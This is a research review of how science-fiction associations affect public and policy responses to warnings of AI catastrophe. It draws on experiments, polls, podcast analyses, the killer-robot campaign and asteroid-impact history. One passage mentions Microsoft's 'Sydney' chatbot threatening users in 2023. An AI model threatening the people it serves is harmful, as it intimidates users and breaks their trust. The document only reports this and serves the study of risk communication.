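Appel and colleagues found that a film can make a future technology clearer without making it more attractive, a result relevant to AI catastrophe stories. They suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. They chose a gentle film, though, and acknowledge that one about a dangerous machine might have produced more negative results.

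In three experiments reported in *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018), Jones and Paris found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics, which many had assumed they would. A list like Young and Carpenter's, which only briefly reminds people of films they saw years ago, may be too weak to show what a complete story does.

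One result does favour the psychological claim. Appel and colleagues describe work by the psychologist David Rapp, whose team put information into stories and then gave readers a quiz about the real world. In their answers, readers relied less on information from fantastic stories than on information from stories with ordinary settings. They may have been treating some of what they read as fiction, though the quiz tested facts and not responses to warnings.

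### Headlines about catastrophe

By 2024, researchers could test warnings about AI on people who had lived with ChatGPT for over a year. The largest such study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, and published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

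Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

People who read the catastrophe headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read no headlines. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment gave a difference of 0.31, but this was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. (They had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many, a few will usually look true by luck.)

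The headlines raised the ratings. They should have lowered them if hearing about an AI catastrophe reminds people of a film and so leaves them less worried than if they had heard nothing. Some people may still have reacted that way, but there can't have been enough of them to outweigh the rest.

A milder version of the psychological claim could still be true. A warning that resembles a film might raise concern, but less than a different warning about the same danger would. Hoes and Gilardi didn't compare cinematic catastrophe headlines with sober ones. All of theirs were written in the style of a serious newspaper, which may have protected them from ridicule. Headlines also tell little of a story, so readers had few steps to find implausible.

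It is also unclear how far people's expectations changed. The clearest results came from a question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, wording that mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. People in all groups still thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

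The study mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from those immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment, with more participants, found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that funders and regulators might still be distracted.

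### Arguments without a story

The effects of stories and headlines are hard to judge without knowing how well plain arguments persuade people. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

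In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. Many of those who lowered it said the argument was fairly compelling. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

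One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. So researchers may not learn much when a reader calls an argument for AI risk compelling.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised readers' risk estimates most, ahead of the more *Terminator*-like arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species. But with about 45 readers for each argument, the order could easily be due to chance. The argument from expert opinion, which doesn't resemble a film, did worst. A commenter suggested that it failed because it mentioned experts who put the risk at 5%, below what many readers already believed.

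These arguments were also rather bare. Another commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* complained that they gave no concrete examples, such as "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for threatening users.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found larger changes of opinion among people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, summarised the case for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

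The participants' average estimate of the risk, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range of probabilities afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 9 of 15 choosing a higher range and none choosing a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none chose a higher range and two chose a lower one.

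The larger rise doesn't show that talks persuade people better than written arguments. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they already put the risk far higher than the AI Impacts sample did. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to look persuaded after listening to Soares for an hour. He also helped write the study.

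Kestin did raise objections at the Harvard event, however, and people still became more worried on average. The results may differ partly because Soares could answer the objections, while readers in the first AI Impacts poll saw counterarguments without replies. Researchers could test this by adding replies to the counterarguments.

### Has anyone compared a story with an argument?

No trial that compares matched versions of an AI catastrophe story and an argument has come to light, but several studies come close.

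*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read about one AI harm, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version told the story of a single victim, and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the victim stories raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

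The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports, but this evidently didn't put readers off. However, the story described a single poisoning, and one commenter doubted that the advice would work for human extinction, where making a scenario specific seems to backfire.

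A story about an imaginary robot can reassure people more than plain information does. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did.

Politicians also respond to stories, at least when the stories are about real events. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organisation sending it, and expert information increased it by about as much. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending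 an online seminar, which legislators can do without believing what they read or risking ridicule.

The closest match is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. One was a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Another came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The other two were an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a *WIRED* article on AI that didn't mention extinction.

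Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became very slightly more concerned, but Field found no significant differences between the texts, even between the scenario and the *WIRED* article. Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing.

Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size will reliably detect only a large difference, of around 0.85 standard deviations, so Field's result doesn't show that stories and arguments work equally well. The texts also differed in author, subject and style. If Russell's did better, that could be because he is famous in the field. One expert complained that a text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is almost exactly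 the reaction that campaigners fear, but a single comment can't show how common that reaction is.

A better trial would need about 2,200 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for the smallest of their three experiments. It would test four versions, covering stories and arguments with and without a resemblance to *The Terminator*. The difference between Bingaman's hopeful and frightening sentences was about 0.17 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 540 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small between two versions.

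## Surveys of why people doubt AI catastrophe

Experiments can measure how a reference to *The Terminator* changes people's opinions on average. To learn what doubters have in mind, researchers can ask them. In the most direct study of this kind, about 3% of the people who rejected a well-known warning about AI mentioned science fiction when they explained why.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities first found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then showed the statement to a new sample, of whom 31% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers in their own words. The researchers recorded the themes in the explanations of those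 who disagreed, and one explanation could contain several.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

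Two people mentioned AI's lack of a physical form, so the percentages imply that roughly 340 people disagreed and about ten of them mentioned science fiction. With numbers this small, the true share among people who reject the statement could easily be anywhere from 1.5% to 5%. Some of the ten or so dismissed worries about AI as science fiction, while others guessed that science fiction was why people worried, which is closer to David Krueger's version of the objection.

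The wording of the statement probably affected the results. It lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which prompts people to compare them, and many did. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%). Someone can give this answer and still believe that AI might cause extinction, so it isn't necessarily a reason for doubt. But excluding everyone who gave it would raise the share who mentioned science fiction to only about 5%, even if none of those ten people had also mentioned other priorities.

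A bigger limitation is that the statement isn't a story, so it gives readers little to compare with a film. People might mention science fiction more often if researchers showed them a detailed scenario and then asked why they doubted it.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know why they reject the statement. They might have an immediate reaction and then look for a reason to explain it, which psychologists call post hoc rationalisation. A person who finds the statement silly because it reminds them of Skynet might write that climate change is more urgent, and sincerely believe that this was why.

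The people who simply said that AI wouldn't cause extinction are especially hard to interpret, because most of them gave no reason. If they were all reacting to a resemblance to films, science fiction would account for about a quarter of the disagreement instead of 3%. There is no evidence that they were, but the survey can't rule it out. The 3% figure could also be too high, since people may say "that's sci-fi" when their doubts come from somewhere else.

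People can also have several reasons for rejecting the statement, each sufficient on its own. Rethink Priorities pointed out that answering the objection someone gave might not change their mind. So even if a campaigner convinced all ten people that the danger has nothing to do with films, some would probably still disagree.

Some influences on people's views are unlikely to appear in their own explanations. One reader of the study suspected that people mostly ask themselves what people like them believe, and that they were put off because the warnings came largely from "nerdy white men". A reply pointed out that in Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of pausing its development. That counts against the idea that the source of the warnings put people off, though people could still be adopting their friends' views.

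Giving people a list of reasons to tick wouldn't solve the problem. More people would probably tick "it sounds like science fiction" than would think to write it, but some would tick it only because it was listed. Experiments avoid the problem because they don't depend on people knowing why they have doubts.

### What podcast guests argue

People who have thought about AI for years might give better reasons than survey respondents do. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used AI language models to break each guest's views into "reasoning chains", each with a conclusion and its supporting premises. Two models did this separately and a third reconciled their answers.

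In a revised version of the paper from September 2026, the optimistic side of the debate about extinction contains 101 chains. Two speakers, in only two of these chains, blame fiction and culture for people's fear. They argue that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and that people overestimate how intelligent robots are. The two chains are under 1% of the 216 on both sides.

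The optimists' most common argument, which appeared in ten chains, was that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. The argument that the danger comes from people misusing AI appeared in eight, and the argument that AI has no evolved drive to dominate anyone appeared in six. A few guests made complaints that resemble the science fiction objection without mentioning fiction, calling the scenarios magical thinking, unfalsifiable speculation, contrived, or a kind of religion. Together with the two chains about fiction, these complaints make up 12 of the 101 chains.

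Four chains from four speakers described machines that become hostile and attack their creators, a pattern that Truong and colleagues label Skynet, Terminator and Frankenstein. More pessimists used this film plot than optimists complained about it. Critics are right that some warnings follow the plot of a film, but these were only four of the 115 chains on the pessimistic side.

The method may have missed casual dismissals. The models summarised each interview and left out digressions before looking for arguments, so a quick joke about the Terminator would probably have been lost. The guests had also agreed to talk for two or three hours, often about their own field, and had better arguments available than "that's a movie plot". Someone with no technical knowledge might rely much more on the resemblance to science fiction. Although the study is good evidence of how well-known people defend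 their optimism at length, it is weak evidence of why members of the public doubt AI catastrophe.

### Believing in the danger without making it a priority

Campaigners can mistake a lack of interest for disbelief. Someone who hears a warning about extinction and does nothing may think it is nonsense, or may believe it but care more about their rent. Making the warning sound nothing like a film could help if they doubt it, but would not help if they already believe it and have more pressing concerns.

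Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll that the magazine *The Argument* conducted of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

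These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes this comparison rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters treated it as a leading issue.

Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls didn't show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Voters may also think that extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Or they may not believe it in the way they believe that prices are rising.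 A person can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without planning around it, and it is hard to tell from a poll whether such a belief is firm.

### The weakest message in the Seismic test

*The Argument* asked voters to rank issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in AI policy. In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

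Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message scored well if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last among themes for most groups, but fourth for people aged 18 to 24.

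Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from earlier psychological research. People avoid reminders of death and resist messages that contain them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also pay more attention to information they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

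They also think films help audiences understand catastrophic risks but can make an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". This combines the psychological claim with its opposite, and the test supports neither because nobody asked respondents whether the messages reminded them of a film.

The study also did not measure belief. Someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone could still have chosen the message about jobs, perhaps because they thought a petition was more likely to protect jobs than to prevent extinction. Because the ranking is relative, one theme had to come last even if all six would have persuaded people to act. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the messages about existential risk made anyone more or less willing to act. The three explanations fit the result, but so would doubt about the danger.

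Trippenbach and colleagues tested a mental health message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the results for its whole theme. They conclude that tangible consequences work better than vivid but detached stories. A single sentence is weak evidence for that, and in Tabi Ward's larger experiment, stories about victims raised concern more than statistics did.

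They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that made the public take the subject more seriously. They think it worked because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If so, a fictional disaster can move people when they know of a real one like it.

A smaller study suggests that people don't automatically dismiss speculative dangers. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, also from October 2025. Participants rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Superintelligence averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other item except the possibility that AI might suffer. Travis M. suggests that suffering came last partly because it seems improbable and because, unlike with superintelligence, no prominent people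 are telling the public to take it seriously. But the survey's short definition of superintelligence mentioned only that it outperforms humans and didn't say that it might kill them, so participants may have been worried about something else.

### Polls since September 2026

Several pollsters asked about extinction after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate. Judging whether these warnings changed public opinion requires an earlier survey, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites one that Yahoo News and YouGov conducted with 1,770 adults in October 2025. Public First conducted a poll for Politico in September 2026. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency, gives that poll's detailed results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of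 the month.

| Poll | When | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| *The Argument* | May and June 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
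| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not |

The pollsters asked different questions, offered different answers and, in the case of *The Argument*, surveyed only registered voters, so their results don't show that belief halved between October and June and then more than doubled by September. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call it unlikely, describe the risk as moderate and say they are very concerned.

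Headlines made the September figures sound stronger than they were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used a figure that matches the 17% and 46% in the Politico poll added together, which includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further. The 7% who saw no risk at all may be more informative. Even if every one of them was thinking of *The Terminator*, outright dismissal was rare. (About 15% gave no answer.)

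Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, so the warnings don't seem to have altered people's general view of AI. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The 52% may still have found autonomous AI plausible, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from the same month, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

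YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Both groups could watch the same films, so films alone are unlikely to explain why only liberals became more worried. Politics is a more likely explanation, though the poll doesn't test it. None of these polls asked people who weren't worried for their reasons.

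## How killer robots and asteroid impacts became serious policy issues

People answer polls in private, so polls reveal little about what an official or a charity will risk saying in public. Two older issues, weapons that choose their own targets and asteroids on course for the Earth, provide better evidence. Both used to sound like film plots, and people who worked on these issues have described how that association held them back, but governments now discuss both seriously.

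Killer robots have been studied more closely than asteroid impacts. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016) draws on long interviews with leading campaigners and on her observations at key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular fiction affects world politics, but they had rarely observed this directly.

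### Why disarmament organisations said no

By 2007 journalists writing about military robots were already referring to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which machines nearly exterminate humanity. A year later Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, told reporters he could see no way for an autonomous robot to distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. In 2009 Sharkey and other scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which asked established disarmament organisations for help.

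Those organisations knew how to run such a campaign, since they had helped bring about treaties against landmines and cluster bombs. But between 2007 and 2010 they avoided autonomous weapons, partly because they worried that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears, as Carpenter explains in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

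The refusals support the social claim that taking such a warning seriously is embarrassing, because the people who refused had reputations to lose. A disarmament group needs diplomats and military lawyers to be willing to talk to it. In a survey experiment, Carpenter found that the "killer robots" label made almost no difference to public opinion. The groups may therefore have been too pessimistic about the public, but the public doesn't decide which groups get meetings in Geneva.

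The interviews may overstate the role of ridicule, since people explaining an old refusal may prefer to say they were afraid of ridicule than that they didn't think the issue mattered. The weapons also had no victims yet, whereas campaigners against landmines could bring survivors to a conference. That would have made the subject hard to take up even without films about killer robots.

Campaigners were right to worry about critics. In May 2014 experts and governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in arguments on the floor, but their opponents did. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. The picture let him suggest, without quoting the campaigners,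 that they had been watching too many films. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends such weapons, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype".

### Science-fictionalization

Science-fictionalization means treating a real issue as fiction, so that anyone who takes it up looks unserious. The term comes from a 2008 article about UFOs by the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall. They took "unidentified" literally, without arguing that aliens had landed, and asked why governments, which usually investigate possible threats, made so little effort to identify the objects.

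They argue that modern states assume only humans can rule, and that states avoid investigating UFOs because one might carry a superior intelligence, which would threaten that assumption. The political scientist Henry Farrell, summarizing the argument on Good Authority, writes that governments build a "regime of truth" in which the idea of UFOs is ridiculous. A simpler explanation is that officials found the evidence poor. The US Defense Department has since opened an office to investigate such sightings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that states must avoid investigating them.

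Carpenter's use of the term doesn't depend on any of that, only on the account of how a subject becomes untouchable. Wendt and Duvall list several practices that keep UFOs off the agenda, including official statements that there is no threat, inquiries that assume their conclusion, secrecy, science-fictionalization in the media, and everyday ridicule of people who show an interest, which teaches others to keep quiet. A newcomer then finds that nobody respectable discusses the subject and takes this as a sign that there is nothing to discuss.

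This goes further than Sandberg's social silliness, which is one person's fear of looking foolish. If enough people stay silent out of that fear, they give each other a reason to keep quiet, and the silence can last even when most of them privately think the subject deserves attention. Disarmament organisations seem to have been in roughly this position around 2009, when each could have taken up autonomous weapons more safely if another had gone first.

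### How campaigners made the subject respectable

Carpenter calls the remedy de-science-fictionalization, meaning campaigners' efforts to anchor an issue in present reality. Campaigners began with the armed drones that the United States was already using, whose targets were chosen by a human operator, and presented autonomous weapons as the next step. Listeners could then imagine an aircraft they had seen on the news working without its operator, instead of an army of metal skeletons.

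Article 36, a British organisation that specialises in weapons and humanitarian law, was the first NGO to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It compared them with more familiar munitions, whose sensors detect a target and set them off. It said that weapons triggered by a victim's presence or proximity can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians, an argument diplomats had been hearing about landmines for years.

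Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, followed in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report of about 50 pages on trends in military robotics and what they meant under humanitarian law. A long, dry legal report is useful because a government lawyer can cite or rebut it without looking silly. The coalition launched in April 2013, about six years after scientists first raised the alarm, and other disarmament groups soon joined.

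Journalists kept bringing up the films, so campaigners chose to mention the resemblance briefly and then move on to the substance. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said that its first press release had told readers it wasn't about the Terminator. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, thought science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentioned it, and that it was effective to address it first and then turn to the real world.

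The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and Wareham liked to say that the campaigners loved robots and just didn't want anyone to weaponise them. The humour was meant to make it harder for critics to call them hysterical.

Finally, the campaigners preferred near-term legal questions to the "Skynet angle". They asked whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, whether it could judge if the harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain, and who would answer for its mistakes. These questions arise even if no machine ever becomes self-aware or turns on its makers. The campaigners also dropped the phrase "killer robots" when talking to governments, and spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" instead.

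This makes the campaign an imperfect model for people who warn of an AI catastrophe. It gained respectability partly by leaving out the machine uprising, which it could do because a weapon that can't recognise a civilian is worrying enough even if it never rebels. For someone whose whole concern is that humanity might lose control of AI, the same omission would remove the point of the warning.

### Was "killer robots" a good name?

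Article 36 avoided science-fiction language in its 2012 statement, which called for a ban on "autonomous armed robots". The group still acknowledged that some people might dismiss such robots as science fiction, and answered that weapons needing less and less human control were already in use. Human Rights Watch took the opposite approach and subtitled its report *The Case against Killer Robots*.

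Garlasco defended the name with a line from *Game of Thrones*, in which a character advises wearing an insult as armour. Another argument for the name was that ordinary people understand "killer robots" at once. A writer in *The Atlantic* called it the smartest thing the movement had done. Carpenter thought the phrase seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign.

Press coverage of the issue drew on science fiction imagery. When the coalition launched in London, a life-size talking robot stood outside the Houses of Parliament beside a ponytailed professor and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (Fortune, 2013) described the scene as having "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". A year later, *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters ran a similar headline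 with an image from *The Terminator*. When the UN's head of disarmament, Angela Kane, said that autonomous weapons should be outlawed, her remarks appeared with a stock photograph of attacking Terminators.

Carpenter doesn't blame the campaign's name. Journalists had been using such images since 2007, long before the campaign existed, and editors rather than authors usually choose the headlines and pictures for opinion pieces. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers. She is right that the name can't have started the habit, but it could still have encouraged it. Editors also weren't responsible for all of the framing. In February 2014, the campaign's own website carried an article by Wareham titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

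Despite the pictures, delegates from 87 countries spoke at the Geneva meeting 13 months after the launch, and a second meeting was soon scheduled. Perhaps the pictures did little harm because diplomats were reading the legal papers, or perhaps they did some harm but the attention outweighed it. The cases of Article 36 and Human Rights Watch don't show which explanation is right, because both groups worked in the same coalition and benefited from whatever publicity it got. The meetings were also far short of the ban both groups wanted.

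The stigma account leaves out one use of science fiction. Carpenter suggested in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that silly references can make an ugly argument less hostile and give opponents a joke to share. Some of the people Melzer's slide was aimed at may have found it funny.

### The giggle factor in asteroid research

Astronomers called the problem the "giggle factor", meaning the laughter or embarrassment that keeps officials and organisations from taking up a strange-sounding risk. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on near-Earth objects, remembered people laughing when anyone said that asteroids could be dangerous and worth looking for. The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) quotes the typical reply as "Yeah, when was the last time?" That joke is about the lack of a precedent, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's absurdity heuristic than to a complaint about Hollywood films.

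The astronomer Clark Chapman wrote the fullest account by a participant, *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). It put the chance of a hit by an object more than a kilometre across at about one in a thousand per century. Scientists had written about the danger since the 1940s, and in 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 1988, Chapman and a colleague offered a paper on the present-day danger to a conference on mass extinctions. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the past, but eventually allowed a poster.

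Politicians who took asteroid impacts seriously risked public ridicule. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about them in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists made fun of him. Quayle was reportedly furious with Pete Worden, the military officer on his staff who had arranged the speech.

Chapman thinks the giggle factor was at least part of the reason NASA wanted little to do with the subject in the early 1990s. He also points to a 1992 workshop in Los Alamos, where weapons scientists proposed using technology from "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence programme, to destroy asteroids. The organisers kept reporters out, and many people concluded that the Cold War's bomb designers were looking for new work. Chapman adds that a senior NASA official saw asteroid searches as competing with the basic science he preferred. NASA had reportedly set aside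 $1.5 million to improve the searches, but had less than $500,000 left when it handed out the money in 1993.

NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1981 but never published the findings. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the main reason was not stigma but that the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, took on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that the agency was nervous about proposals to use nuclear weapons on asteroids.

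### After the comet and the films

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The largest struck with a force of about six million megatons, over 200 times the power of the world's nuclear arsenal at its peak, according to Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress*. Amateurs with small telescopes could see dark spots as large as the Earth. Chapman writes that the impacts turned a "theoretical curiosity" into a distinct possibility in the public mind. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast credit the impacts with giving "significant impetus" to the agency's search programme.

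But the programme didn't start until 1998. Congress asked NASA for a plan before the last fragment had hit, and Shoemaker, again overcommitted, took nearly a year to deliver one. The plan would have cost about $60 million over ten years. NASA quietly passed it to Congress in August 1995 but recommended not starting, because money was tight. Congress held no hearings. By then the public had lost interest in the comet, and some of the issue's supporters in Congress had left.

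On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028, and they withdrew the warning the next day. The mistake made Chapman fear for his profession's credibility, but he also reports that the scare revived interest in Congress, which the careful plan of 1995 had failed to do.

Two films about impacts came out in the summer of 1998, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. On 21 May a House subcommittee questioned NASA about asteroids. *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo on the hearing, describes members of both parties pressing the agency to do more, which suggests that resembling a film plot does not always discredit a warning. The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million to beam pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms but not a few million to look for asteroids. Another member asked whether there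 had to be a calamity before anyone took the subject seriously. NASA replied that it had doubled the search budget to $3 million and meant to find 90% of the objects over a kilometre wide within a decade.

Chapman thought the films were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the danger, but they came too late to have started the policy process. NASA had adopted the 90% goal before 1998, and early that year the official in charge of exploring the solar system decided to expand the searches. He had set the date of a planning meeting before the false alarm in March. The films may have made the hearing livelier and the promises harder to drop. Scientific American describes them as Hollywood's response to the comet, so some of the influence people credit to the films may be due to the comet's collision with Jupiter.

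The asteroid films also caused some trouble. *Armageddon* featured an asteroid the size of Texas, which Chapman called impossibly large, and one reporter kept pursuing a suspicion that an astronomer had invented the March scare to publicise a film. But nobody seems to have minded that astronomers took their name for the search, "Spaceguard", from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

In *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, Chapman (2001) described the danger as "once the purview of science fiction" but now widely accepted. Worden, who had arranged Quayle's speech and was by now a general, complained in *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (2002) that the giggle factor among scientists and national security officials still meant that little got done. He blamed too much attention to the kind of asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which makes for great films. His colleagues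 answered that something that happens every 50 million years could wait. That is a reasonable position for a military planner, and Worden may have mistaken an argument about priorities for ridicule.

His solution, like that of the robot campaigners, was to talk about smaller, more immediate dangers. American satellites detected about 30 small asteroids a year exploding in the upper atmosphere. One that exploded over the Mediterranean in June 2002 released about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. If it had exploded a few hours earlier over India or Pakistan, which were then close to war, either country might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

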